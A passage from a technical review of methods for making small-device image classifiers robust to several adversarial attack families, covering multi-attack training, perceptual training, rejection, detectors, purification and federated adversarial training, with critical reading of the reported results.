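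| Fine-tuning | Clean | Norms | Semantic | Weighted average | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.90% | 31.13% | 35.88% | 33.51% | – |
| Fixed rotation | 82.92% | 53.95% | 48.51% | 51.23% | 2,375 |
| SAT | 84.62% | 53.81% | 49.00% | 51.41% | 2,387 |
| E-AT | 83.56% | 52.86% | 50.14% | 51.50% | 2,391 |
| avg | 84.56% | 53.47% | 49.46% | 51.46% | 47,241 |
| PCGrad | 84.44% | 53.78% | 50.36% | 52.07% | 47,824 |
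| CAS | 85.26% | 52.91% | 50.67% | 51.79% | 2,408 |

CAS raised accuracy by almost 22 points under the norm-based attacks and almost 15 under the semantic attacks, and it also improved clean accuracy. It took 40 minutes, compared with about 13 hours for "avg", which runs all 21 attacks on every batch. PCGrad had a slightly higher weighted average than CAS but took 20 times as long.

Nearly all of this improvement comes from training on all the attacks rather than from how CAS chooses between them. SAT, which chooses at random, comes within 0.4 points of CAS, about as much as either method varies between runs. The bandit rule made more difference on SVHN, the dataset of house numbers, where CAS averaged 57.8% and SAT 55.9%. Without the reward for effects on other attacks, CAS fell to 55.8% there.

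On MultiRobustBench, the benchmark by Dai and colleagues, CAS beat the listed competitor on one of four network designs and trailed by 0.3 to 2.5 points on the other three. On two of those three, though, it used a fraction of the competitor's computation.

Wang and colleagues do not report union accuracy, which may be far below these averages of about 50%. They set the strength of each semantic attack so that the original network usually kept between 20% and 60% accuracy, so these figures cannot be compared with those from other studies.

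More importantly, they tested the networks on the same 21 attacks used in training, so the results don't show how well the networks resist unseen families. One smaller experiment, in which they added the semantic attacks to training in groups of three, gives a hint. Accuracy under the glitch, kaleidoscope and blur attacks clearly improved once the networks were trained on them, which suggests that training on the earlier attacks had not fully protected against these three.

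### Mixtures of experts, and what fits on a device

All the methods so far change only the training, so they don't affect the finished network's size or speed. A manufacturer could run them on a server and ship the trained network to existing hardware. However, these experiments do not show whether a network small enough for that hardware can resist several attack families. The smallest CIFAR-10 network tested, ResNet-18, has about 11 million weights, roughly 11 times what a 1 MB chip can store at 8 bits each. The experiments also did not include quantised versions.

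A mixture-of-experts network is larger than a standard one because it stores several versions, or experts, of some of its layers. A small router picks one version for each image. Zhang and Wang (2026) use this design in *Robust CurveMoE* because they expect protection against attacks bounded by different norms to compete for the same weights.

They first train one network against L1 attacks and another against L∞ attacks, with weights w₁ and w₂. They then connect the two with a curve:

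w(t) = (1 − t)² · w₁ + 2t(1 − t) · b + t² · w₂, for t from 0 to 1

Training adjusts only b, which bends the curve, and uses MSD to make the networks along it resist attacks under all three norms. Networks near each end remain best against the norm used to train that end, while L2 accuracy peaks in between. Zhang and Wang pick four networks from this curve, the best on clean pictures and the best against each norm. They copy three especially sensitive layers from each and share the remaining layers.

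On CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet-28-10, the mixture reached a union accuracy of 18.23%, compared with 15.21% for MSD and 15.86% for ERMC, an earlier method that uses a single network from such a curve. The mixture also had higher clean accuracy than MSD, at 58.3% compared with 54.7%. Union accuracy was low for all three methods, which shows how hard the problem becomes with 100 categories.

The router gives attackers a new target. Zhang and Wang designed an L∞ attack that steers each picture to the L1 expert and makes that expert misclassify it, which cut accuracy to 14.58%. If this attack used the same test pictures, including it caps union accuracy at 14.58%, slightly below MSD's, so the mixture loses its advantage. They had already limited the damage by excluding experts that were too weak under any one norm. When they allowed weaker experts, accuracy under ordinary L∞ attacks rose from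 19.7% to 22.3%, but accuracy under the targeted attack fell to 9.7%.

A mixture adds little computation per image because only one version of each layer runs, but the device has to store every version. Zhang and Wang do not report the number of weights. A WideResNet-28-10 has about 36 million, and its largest single layers have about 3.7 million each. If the three copied layers were this size, the extra versions would add about 33 million weights and nearly double the network's size.

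The same design might just fit on an IoT device if the network were much smaller. If the copied layers hold half the weights of the 96 KB CIFAR-10 model from the MLPerf Tiny benchmark, four versions of them plus the shared half would take 48 + 4 × 48 = 240 KB. The 325 KB person detector would grow to about 810 KB, leaving little room for other software on a 1 MB chip. The extra storage could instead hold a larger ordinary network, but Zhang and Wang do not compare the mixture with a single network of equal size. Giving each device a different specialist would avoid the extra storage, but each device would remain weak against the other attack families.

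### Several strengths or several families

Some proposals for training on multiple attacks vary only the attack strength. *Adversarial Attack*, an early article from Duke University about smart devices, points out that training at one strength protects only within a narrow range. It proposes training at several strengths, chosen by a random walk, which searches by making small random changes. The choice matters because each added strength lengthens training. The article also considers hardware cost and quantisation loss, which most work on multiple families ignores.

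Training on a weak attack as well as a strong one can help even under a single norm, where every change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255. PGD mostly finds perturbations near the edge of the budget, so a network trained only at 8/255 may learn to resist those while failing on smaller ones. Khamaiseh and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained only on strong attacks became less accurate under weak ones.

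The Various Attacks method gradually raises attack strength while rotating through several attacks. It also uses the strongest attacks on the categories where the network is currently least robust. The paper that proposes it cites a finding that accuracy varies far more between categories after adversarial training, with 28 times the variance seen after ordinary training. A doorbell camera's average robust accuracy might therefore look acceptable even if attackers could easily hide a person from it.

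Neither varying the strength nor rotating search methods within one norm adds a new attack family.

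## Can a model be protected against attack families it was never trained on?

A model can gain some protection against attack families it never trained on, but the gains so far are modest and usually come with lower accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the best training methods raise union accuracy over four attacks from a few percent to between 12% and 29%. The alternative is to add a check or a cleaning step around the model. Reported detection rates are near-perfect for several checks, but mostly against attackers who don't take the checks into account.

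### Training on changes that people would not notice

Because norms match human eyesight poorly, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, keep the min–max objective but limit the attacker by a learned measure of visual similarity:

min over w of E [ max over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of L(w, x′, y) ]

The distance d, called LPIPS, compares the values that two pictures produce inside a neural network:

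d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

φ(x) consists of the activations at each position in each layer, scaled to length 1 and adjusted for the size of the layer. Suppose the activations at one position are (3, 4) for the original picture and (4, 3) for the altered one. They scale to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.28 apart. If the altered picture's activations were (6, 8) instead, they would scale to (0.6, 0.8), the same as the original's, and add nothing to the distance.

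Laidlaw and colleagues compared this measure with human judgment. They showed online workers 2,800 pairs of pictures, each picture for one second, and asked whether the two differed. Across seven kinds of attack, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of "different" answers when the activations came from AlexNet, an older image classifier.

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) then trains on a fast, approximate attack within this distance. The table shows results for ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. The warping attack, StAdv, shifts pixels slightly, and the recolouring attack, ReColorAdv, changes colours consistently across the whole picture. PAT did not train on any of the four attacks.

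| Training | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 1 | Warping | Recolouring | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| All four, "max" method | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| PAT, distance from the network itself | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
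| PAT, distance from AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

PAT matched or beat the network trained on all four attacks and took a quarter of the time to train. The AlexNet version had the highest union accuracy, but its clean accuracy was 15 points lower than with L∞ training. On 100 ImageNet categories, with JPEG changes as a fifth attack, PAT reached a union accuracy of 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for L2 training. Its clean accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 75.3% for L2 training and 89.1% for ordinary training.

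It is debatable whether these attacks count as unseen. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) point out in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* that the perceptual set already contains a large part of the four families. PAT seems to work mainly by training on a larger set of changes, so there is little reason to expect it to protect against changes outside that set. Stickers and thick fog are outside it because people can see them.

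PAT also gives little protection against attacks within the set it trains on. A slower and stronger perceptual attack left the AlexNet version with 9.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the other version with 2.1%. Either the fast attack used in training misses many harmful changes, or a ResNet-50 can't learn to withstand such a large set of changes. If the second explanation is right, a network small enough for a microcontroller would presumably do worse, but Laidlaw and colleagues did not test PAT on networks that small.

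### Keeping the scores steady

Variation regularisation leaves the training set of changes alone and makes the network's scores vary less within it. Dai and colleagues, who proposed it in the same 2022 paper, define the variation over a set T as

V(T) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

Here h(x) is the list of raw scores, and T(x) contains every version of the picture x that the real attacker can produce. If T(x) includes the whole training set S(x), then

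worst-case loss under T − worst-case loss under S ≤ ρ · V(T)

where ρ is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the scores. The reasoning is short. The worst picture in S(x) and the worst picture in T(x) both belong to T(x), so on average their scores are no further apart than V(T), and their losses no further apart than ρ times that.

Engineers can't compute V(T), the variation over the unknown set T, because they don't know what T contains. The method therefore assumes that V(T) ≤ s(V(S)), where V(S) is the variation over the training set and s, the expansion function, is an increasing function with s(0) = 0. Under that assumption, reducing V(S) also lowers the upper bound on V(T).

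For example, if L∞ changes of up to 0.1 are allowed, the three-input classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) can give the picture (0.3, 0.5, 0.4) any score between −0.05 and 0.65, a variation of 0.7. Doubling the budget doubles the variation to 1.4, so here s(v) = 2v. With the loss ln(1 + e^(−score)), ρ is at most 1, so the bound limits the increase in worst-case loss to 1.4. The actual increase is only 0.19, from 0.72 to 0.91, which makes the bound about seven times too large. Dai and colleagues warn that it may predict the real loss poorly.

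An expansion function provably exists between norms for a class of linear models, but the evidence for neural networks is only empirical. Across 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 for each training norm, the variation over larger L∞ and L2 sets stayed below a fairly shallow straight line. That result is encouraging for norms but does not cover stickers.

The training objective adds the variation to the usual adversarial loss:

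min over w of the average of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(w, x′, y) + λ · max over x′, x″ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂ ]

The table gives CIFAR-10 results with and without the extra term. In the last three columns, a picture counts only if it also withstands the training attack. The union also covers L2 changes of 1 and recolouring.

| Network and training | λ | Clean | Training attack | L∞, 12/255 | Warping | Union |
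|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, L2 0.5 | 0 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 6.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-18, L2 0.5 | 1 | 85.2% | 67.4% | 13.4% | 34.4% | 11.8% |
| ResNet-18, L∞ 8/255 | 0 | 82.8% | 47.5% | 28.1% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| ResNet-18, L∞ 8/255 | 0.5 | 72.9% | 48.8% | 33.7% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| WideResNet-28-10, L∞ 8/255 | 0 | 85.9% | 49.9% | 28.7% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10, L∞ 8/255 | 0.7 | 72.7% | 49.9% | 35.1% | 25.3% | 14.7% |

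Most of the gain is against warping. The gain came with a drop in clean accuracy of about three points after L2 training but 10 to 13 points after L∞ training, so L2 training looks like the better starting point. All union accuracies remain below 15%.

Combining the two methods gave a much better balance of accuracy on clean and attacked images than either method alone. With a perceptual budget of 0.5, PAT alone had a clean accuracy of 86.6% and a union accuracy of 2.1% over the four attacks in the PAT table. Adding the variation term lowered clean accuracy to 85.1% and raised union accuracy to 24.9%, while accuracy under L∞ and L2 attacks fell by about seven points each. However, nearly all of the improvement appeared between λ = 0.05, where union accuracy was 3.7%, and λ = 0.1. A change this abrupt should be tested again with other attacks, because flatter scores may simply have made the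 warping attack's search harder.

In 2025 a partly different team removed one of the assumptions. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, prove a bound that holds for any two attacks, even if neither set of changes contains the other. Apart from a small sampling term, the gap between the two losses depends on how far each attack can move the scores from those of the unaltered picture. Training can directly shrink only the part that belongs to the attack it knows. Their penalty is

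max over x′ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂

which is close to TRADES with an ordinary distance in place of the KL divergence.

Dai and colleagues report that the penalty raised union accuracy over L2, warping and recolouring attacks by 5.48 points. They measured this after fine-tuning the networks on the new attacks, so the figure shows how well the networks adapted, rather than how well they resisted a family they had not been trained on. However, the penalty did make an L2-trained CIFAR-10 network clearly more resistant to warping before any fine-tuning. At that stage, even a penalty computed with random noise helped, and it takes much less computation because it doesn't require generating an attack.

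### Letting the model reject pictures

A classifier that can reject a picture has an easier task than one that must label it correctly, because it only needs to detect that something is wrong. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) trains a network to assign low confidence to altered pictures. The device then rejects any picture whose highest class probability falls below a threshold.

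During training, the attack looks for the change that makes the network most confident in a wrong category:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of max over k ≠ y of f_k(x + δ)

where f_k is the probability of category k. The network then learns to give the altered picture these probabilities:

target = λ · (all weight on the correct category) + (1 − λ) · (equal weight on all K categories)

λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))^10

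With ten categories and a change of a tenth of the budget, λ is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so the target for the correct category is about 41%. At half the budget, λ is about 0.001, and the target is about 10% for every category. Half of each batch is unaltered pictures with their ordinary labels. Stutz and colleagues expect the network's confidence to stay low for changes beyond the budget, including those from other attack families. Standard adversarial training teaches the network to answer confidently right up to the edge of the budget, and they argue that this confidence can't be meaningfully extended beyond it.

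The threshold lets the device reject at most 1% of the unaltered pictures it would have classified correctly. The table gives error rates among the pictures that get past the threshold. The standard adversarially trained network could also reject pictures. Both networks trained only on L∞ changes of 0.03.

| Test | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, calibrated | SVHN, standard | SVHN, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
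| Unaltered pictures | 15.5% | 6.7% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| L∞, 0.03 (trained) | 62.7% | 68.4% | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| L∞, 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| L2, 2 | 98.4% | 52.2% | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| L1, 24 | 98.4% | 58.8% | 99.5% | 31.7% |
| L0, 10 | 74.4% | 23.0% | 73.6% | 3.5% |
| Any change to a 3-pixel border | 78.7% | 66.1% | 33.6% | 3.7% |

The L2 budget is four times the conventional one and the L1 budget is twice the conventional one, so these are hard tests. The calibrated network did far better on them than the standard one and lost little clean accuracy. With no rejection, it classified 89.9% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 91.7% after ordinary training and 83.4% after standard adversarial training. It still failed on more than half of the CIFAR-10 pictures under most attacks.

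The attackers in these tests knew about the threshold and searched for confident mistakes, using seven attacks and up to 50 restarts. The evidence for this defence is therefore stronger than for most defences that reject images. But the calibrated network was hard to search. On SVHN, the best single run produced 23.6% errors under L∞ and all 84 runs together produced 39.1%, so a better attack might well find more.

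Checking a threshold takes a device almost no computation, but the network had 4.3 million weights, about four times as many as a 1 MB chip can store at 8 bits each. Every rejection also counts as a success under this method, even though a doorbell that rejects a picture of an intruder still fails to report the intruder unless rejections trigger an alert.

### A detector for IoT cameras

A separate detector can look for signs of an attack without changing the classifier. *Securing IoT Vision Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns only from unaltered pictures, so every attack is new to it. It reads the activations in two layers of the classifier and combines two scores.

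- The first score uses the mean and standard deviation of each channel. It measures how closely they resemble the average for the category that the classifier chose.
- The second uses a longer list of statistics, f, and measures how unusual the list is with the Mahalanobis distance, √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)). Here μ is the average list for unaltered pictures and Σ describes how the statistics vary together. For a single statistic, this is just the number of standard deviations from the average.

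Wang and colleagues report results as AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked image a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Their main attack was AdvGAN, in which a trained generator network produces the perturbation in one pass.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | ε | AUROC, VGG16 | AUROC, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
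| AdvGAN | 0.05 | 0.949 | 0.988 |
| AdvGAN | 0.1 | 0.975 | 0.9937 |
| FGSM | 0.05 | 0.960 | 0.916 |
| FGSM | 0.1 | 0.956 | 0.989 |
| PGD | 0.05 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| C&W | none | 0.800 | 0.857 |

The detector's AUROC was above 0.95 against FGSM and PGD, as the paper's summary says, except against FGSM at a budget of 0.05 on ResNet50. Its low scores against C&W are more worrying, because that attack looks for the smallest change that works. The other attacks were tested only at budgets of 0.05 (about 13/255) or more, well above the usual 8/255, so the detector may do worse against attacks of ordinary size. Deep kNN, which compares an image's activations with those of its nearest neighbours, had a higher AUROC than the detector against AdvGAN on ResNet50 at three of the four budgets.

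On a desktop graphics card, the detector took 2.17 milliseconds per picture with ResNet50 and used 348 MB of memory. For one VGG16 layer, Σ has 1,033 × 1,033 entries, which fill about 8.5 MB at 8 bytes each. (The paper gives 8 GB, apparently by mistake.) Even at one byte each, they would slightly exceed the storage of a 1 MB chip, and the detector needs two layers. The full detector could run on a gateway in the building but not on a microcontroller. The first score alone needs about 10 KB, but its AUROC on VGG16 at ε = 0.05 was only 0.837.

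Wang and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the detector. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detection methods with such attacks. Stutz and colleagues also tested an earlier detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, and the error rate on CIFAR-10 reached 94.1% under L∞ attacks that did not directly target the detector.

### Why a high AUROC can still mean many false alarms

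Suppose a camera takes 100,000 pictures a day and an attacker has altered 10 of them. Suppose also that 0.63% of ordinary pictures score as more suspicious than every attacked picture, and the rest score as less suspicious than all of them. This gives an AUROC of 0.9937, the detector's figure for AdvGAN. Any threshold low enough to catch even one attack also flags those ordinary pictures, about 630 a day. If it catches all 10 attacks, only one alarm in 64 is real.

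Another detector with the same AUROC might score 0.63% of attacked pictures as less suspicious than every ordinary picture and separate all the rest perfectly. It could catch more than 99% of attacks with no false alarms. AUROC doesn't distinguish these two detectors because it averages over every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use.

The useful measure is the share of attacks caught at a fixed, very low false-alarm rate. Stutz and colleagues therefore fixed the rate at 1% instead of reporting AUROC. On this camera, a 1% rate would still mean about 1,000 false alarms a day. For half of the alarms to be real, the rate would have to be about 0.01%. CIFAR-10 is too small to measure performance properly at that rate, because its 10,000 test pictures would produce only about one false alarm.

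### Detecting attacks from a chip's power use

The buyer of a device with a locked model can't read the model's activations but can measure the device's power use. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) uses these measurements to detect attacks on microcontrollers. The idea is that an attacked picture of a 0 that the network reads as a 6 produces different activations from a real 6, and so a slightly different pattern of power use.

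The method needs about 100 ordinary inputs for each category. The owner records the power drawn during the network's last layer, filters out most of the noise, and picks one recording per category as a template. The correlations of the other recordings with the template have a mean r̄ and a standard deviation s. For each new picture, the method correlates the recording with the template of the predicted category to get r and applies a t-test, which for a single recording amounts to

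t = (r − r̄) / s

It raises an alarm if the probability of a deviation that large is below 10⁻⁵, which requires a t-value of about 4.7 in either direction.

Paul and Zuzak tested two microcontrollers with three small models, one of which recognises spoken words. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and three versions of C&W, under L0, L2 and L∞. Out of 318,400 inputs, the method missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms. They do not say how many of those inputs were ordinary, so the false-alarm rate is uncertain. If the correlations follow a bell curve, a threshold of 10⁻⁵ would give about one false alarm a day on the camera that takes 100,000 pictures a day. They checked the bell curve on 100 recordings, too few to show how often ordinary pictures fall beyond 4.7 standard deviations.

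The detector needs only a 10-ohm resistor in the power supply, a converter to digitise the voltage, and about 10 KB of memory for each recording. Analysis on the chip adds about 1.6 milliseconds per picture. If a second chip does the analysis, an alarm takes between 13 and 871 milliseconds, depending on the connection. It is unclear how the on-chip version would capture the signal. The filter keeps a signal at 26.25 MHz, which takes more than 52.5 million samples a second to capture directly. The external converter manages 105 million, but the chips' own converters manage only about 5 million.

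The owner has to repeat the calibration for each combination of hardware and model, and again as the device ages. Temperature also affects power use, which could be a problem for a doorbell used year-round. Paul and Zuzak did not test the method outdoors.

They did test an attacker who knows the detector's threshold. The attacker started with a large perturbation and shrank it until the detector stopped flagging the input, but by then the network always classified the input correctly again. (The paper gives the number of trials as 20,500 in one place and 500 in another.) A capable attacker could also search for a perturbation that makes the last layer's activations resemble those of an ordinary image from the wrong class, since the power pattern reflects those activations. Until someone tries this, the near-perfect results apply mainly to attackers who don't adapt their search to the detector.

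### Stickers with a new design

Detectors can fail on a new attack even within a single family. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) put ten adversarial patches on photographs from ImageNet and COCO, another large image collection. They trained simple classifiers on features from a large pretrained network to tell patched photographs from clean ones.

The best detector was right on about 99% of photographs when it was tested on the same patch it was trained on. With training on one patch and testing on the other nine, the best average accuracy was 79.9% on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet. Adding random noise to the test photographs lowered these figures by another five or six points. All ten patches belong to the same attack family, so changing the printed design was enough to make detection much less accurate.

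The best features also came from different models, VGG16 (a conventional image network) for familiar patches and a vision transformer for new ones. An engineer who chose a detector by its accuracy on familiar patches would therefore have missed the best one for new patches.

At 80% accuracy, a detector that errs equally often on clean and patched photographs would raise about 20,000 false alarms a day on the camera in the example. The standard vision transformer also has about 86 million weights, far too many for a microcontroller. A detector built by fine-tuning MobileNet-V2, a network designed for phones, did slightly better on average on ImageNet, though its results varied more from patch to patch. Kumar and Agarwal did not test patches designed to escape detection.

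The patches transferred well to MobileNet-V2, a network of the kind that IoT devices use. They cut its accuracy from 78.1% to 51.6%, although their designers had optimised them against three other networks.

### Cleaning the picture first

Purification tries to remove the perturbation before the classifier receives the picture. Feature Squeezing and Pixel Defend, which Costa and Pinto tried on microcontroller models, are simple versions. The stronger modern version uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. It first adds noise to the incoming picture:

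x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z

Here *z* is random noise with standard deviation 1, and *a* is a number slightly below 1. If *a* is 0.95, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.22, while an L∞ perturbation of 8/255 changes each value by at most about 0.03. The noise therefore masks the perturbation. As the generator removes the noise step by step, it fills in what an ordinary picture would probably contain.

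Because the generator never trains on attacks, purification should in principle work against any family that makes small changes. The choice of *a* limits this protection, because more noise removes larger perturbations but also erases details that the classifier needs. A sticker is large and bold enough to survive moderate noise, so defences against patches work differently. Kumar and Agarwal list one from 2023, DIFFender, that uses a diffusion model to locate the patch.

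The attack by Kassis, Hengartner and Yu showed that some of the protection first reported existed only because it was hard to compute gradients through a generator that adds random noise and runs many times per picture.

Diffusion models are also too large and slow for small devices. A standard one for CIFAR-10 has about 36 million weights, roughly 36 times what a 1 MB chip can store at 8 bits, and typically runs dozens of times for each picture. A camera could send its pictures to a server for cleaning, but it would need a constant connection, and households would have to accept that the pictures leave the device.

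## How can devices already in use be defended against a new attack family?

When a new attack appears, a manufacturer can fine-tune its model on that attack within hours and send the result to every device that accepts updates. Fine-tuning on the new attack alone weakens protection against older ones, but several methods limit the loss. FDA3, a method proposed for IoT, has the devices train the new model together, but its experiments do not include a new attack family. When devices share a model, an attacker who gains access to it on one device can prepare images that fool the rest.

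### The time between discovery and repair

Suppose a company ships doorbells trained against L2 changes, and a year later a research group publishes a warping attack that fools them. Dai and colleagues, in their 2025 work on continual robust training, describe the company's goal with two limits on the loss:

loss ≤ δ_unknown, while any attack has been known for less than Δt

loss ≤ δ_known, at all other times

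The loss here is measured under the worst known attack on each picture. δ_unknown is the higher limit that the company tolerates for a short time, and Δt is the grace period for bringing the loss back down.

For a doorbell, Δt has to cover noticing and reproducing the attack, then fine-tuning, quantising, testing and distributing the new model. Dai and colleagues measure only the training time and assume that the company finds out about the attack. If a criminal keeps the attack secret, the company has no reason to start work on an update. Devices that cannot receive updates depend entirely on the original training for protection.

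### FDA3: devices that train together

Song, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *FDA3*, propose to spread the work over the devices through federated learning, in which devices train a shared model on their own data and send a server only the resulting gradients. It works as follows:

1. The server keeps a library of known attacks, stored as program code, and assigns one or more of them to each device.
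2. Each device collects ordinary pictures that the model classifies with high confidence, and uses the model's answers as labels.
3. The device runs its assigned attacks on these pictures.
4. It computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of ordinary and altered pictures, giving both equal weight, and sends this gradient to the server.
5. The server averages the gradients from all devices, updates the model and sends the new weights back. Steps 4 and 5 then repeat.

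The server thus minimises the average loss across all devices. This resembles Tramèr and Boneh's "avg" method, except that each image is subjected only to the attacks assigned to its device.

The pictures never leave the device, which protects privacy when the camera is in a home or factory. This protection is incomplete, because Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han showed in 2019 that training pictures can sometimes be reconstructed from gradients. In step 2, if an attacker can already make the model confidently wrong, the device may also collect the attacker's pictures and train on them with the wrong labels.

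Song and colleagues simulated ten devices, each with 100 pictures. They assigned each of five attacks (FGSM, BIM, JSMA, DeepFool and the L2 version of C&W) to two devices. The devices trained for 50 rounds, starting from a LeNet network for MNIST digits or a ResNet for CIFAR-10. For comparison, they trained single devices on one attack each, and one device on all five.

The jointly trained model was the most accurate under every attack on both datasets. On MNIST, it was 13.5 percentage points more accurate under DeepFool than a device trained only on that attack, and only 0.08 points less accurate than the original model on unaltered digits. Song and colleagues then tested SIMBA, an attack left out of training that changes a picture in randomly chosen directions. The jointly trained model was 73.8% accurate on MNIST, compared with 71.9% for the single device trained on all five attacks.

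They also increased the number of devices, keeping the same five attacks.

| Test | 10 devices | 50 devices |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, JSMA | 85.4% | 87.8% |
| MNIST, SIMBA (not in training) | 73.8% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-10, BIM | 73.5% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-10, SIMBA (not in training) | 42.2% | 49.1% |

Song and colleagues conclude that the method protects devices from new attacks and resists more attacks as more devices with varied experience join.

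### Does the SIMBA test support that conclusion?

SIMBA is a new search method but not a new attack family. Song and colleagues class it as an L2 attack, along with C&W and DeepFool, and four of the ten devices had trained on those two. The experiments include only attacks from the L∞, L2 and L0 families used in training, so they give no evidence about warping, fog or stickers.

The comparisons also mix the effect of sharing defences with the effect of having more pictures. The ten devices together had 1,000 different pictures and 1,000 adversarial examples, while the single device trained on all five attacks had 100 pictures and 500 adversarial examples. With 50 devices, the total rose to 5,000 pictures but the number of attacks stayed at five, so the gain of 6.9 points under SIMBA on CIFAR-10 can't come from a wider range of attacks. The extra pictures are the most likely cause.

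Averaging after every batch is almost the same calculation as training on one computer. Ten devices that each send the gradient for 100 pictures give the server the same average as a single batch of 1,000, so a manufacturer that already has suitable pictures could train much the same model on its own server. FDA3 is useful when the best training pictures are on the devices and can't leave them.

The attack in these tests was also fairly weak, because Song and colleagues built the adversarial examples against the initial model, which every device had before the joint training. An attack on the updated model would probably do more damage. They justify using the initial model by assuming that devices receive updates faster than attackers can extract the current model. But SIMBA only queries the model and doesn't need its weights, so anyone who buys a device could run it on the latest version.

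One workstation with a desktop graphics card simulated all the devices. The 96 KB CIFAR-10 model from the MLPerf Tiny benchmark has roughly 96,000 weights, so one gradient at 4 bytes per weight takes about 384 KB. Over fifty rounds, a device would send about 19 MB and receive the same amount. A Wi-Fi doorbell could manage that easily, but it would be a heavy load for a battery-powered sensor in a field. Training also needs far more working memory than running a finished model, because the device must keep intermediate results for the backward pass.

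### Joint training on devices of unequal power

Weaker devices could train in the ordinary way instead of adversarially, but the shared network would lose much of its protection. *FADE* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) simulated 100 devices that jointly trained a VGG-11 network on CIFAR-10. When all of them trained adversarially, the network had 64.7% accuracy on clean images and 33.3% under L∞ PGD attack. When only 20 did, clean accuracy rose to 74.8% but accuracy under attack fell to 19.2%.

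FADE instead cuts the network into modules, each a few layers long, and lets a weak device train one module at a time. A small extra output layer on each module provides a loss, so the device can train the module without loading the rest of the network. With 20 devices training the whole network and 80 training halves of it, robust accuracy recovered to 32.2%. With the network cut into four modules, a weak device had to load over 70% fewer weights, and robust accuracy was 29.3%.

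*FedProphet* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a later method from some of the same researchers, trains the modules in order and freezes each one before starting the next. Suppose an attacker who changes the picture by up to 8/255 can shift the output of module 1 by a distance of at most 2. If module 2 withstands every input change of up to 2, no such attack can defeat the two modules together. The same reasoning applies to each later module.

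This guarantee requires training against changes so large that, in practice, accuracy falls too much. FedProphet instead starts with a fraction of that size, such as 0.3, and raises the fraction by 0.1 whenever clean accuracy gets too far ahead of robust accuracy. The proof doesn't cover training with these smaller changes, so the protection has to be measured. The table gives the results under 20-step PGD at 8/255 for devices drawn uniformly at random from a list of common hardware.

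| Dataset and network | Training | Memory needed | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | Whole network | 302 MB | 79.7% | 56.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | FedProphet | 60 MB | 77.8% | 59.2% |
| Caltech-256, ResNet34 | Whole network | 1,130 MB | 46.6% | 19.8% |
| Caltech-256, ResNet34 | FedProphet | 224 MB | 45.0% | 19.7% |

FedProphet needed a fifth of the memory and finished 1.9 to 10.8 times faster, mainly because devices no longer had to swap data between memory and storage. Its robust accuracy fell to 14.9% on Caltech-256, a dataset with 256 categories, when weak devices were more common.

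Even 60 MB is almost 190 times the 320 kB of working memory on a popular microcontroller, and Tang and colleagues simulated hardware with between 1 and 16 GB. The finished VGG16 must also fit on the device. A small network that needed a fifth of the memory to train reached 66.6% clean and 54.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. VGG16 scored 13 points higher on unaltered pictures but only about 2.5 points higher under attack. FADE and FedProphet make it easier for weak devices to take part in training, but both use only L∞ changes for training and testing.

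Another way to save memory is to freeze a pretrained network and train only small added matrices. Qi, Xue and colleagues (2025) found in *Lorica* that this method suits large networks better than small ones. The method raised the robust accuracy of ViT-B, a large vision transformer, from 59.0% to 62.1%, but lowered that of ResNet-18 from 54.4% to 46.7%. Training still took at least 450 MB of memory.

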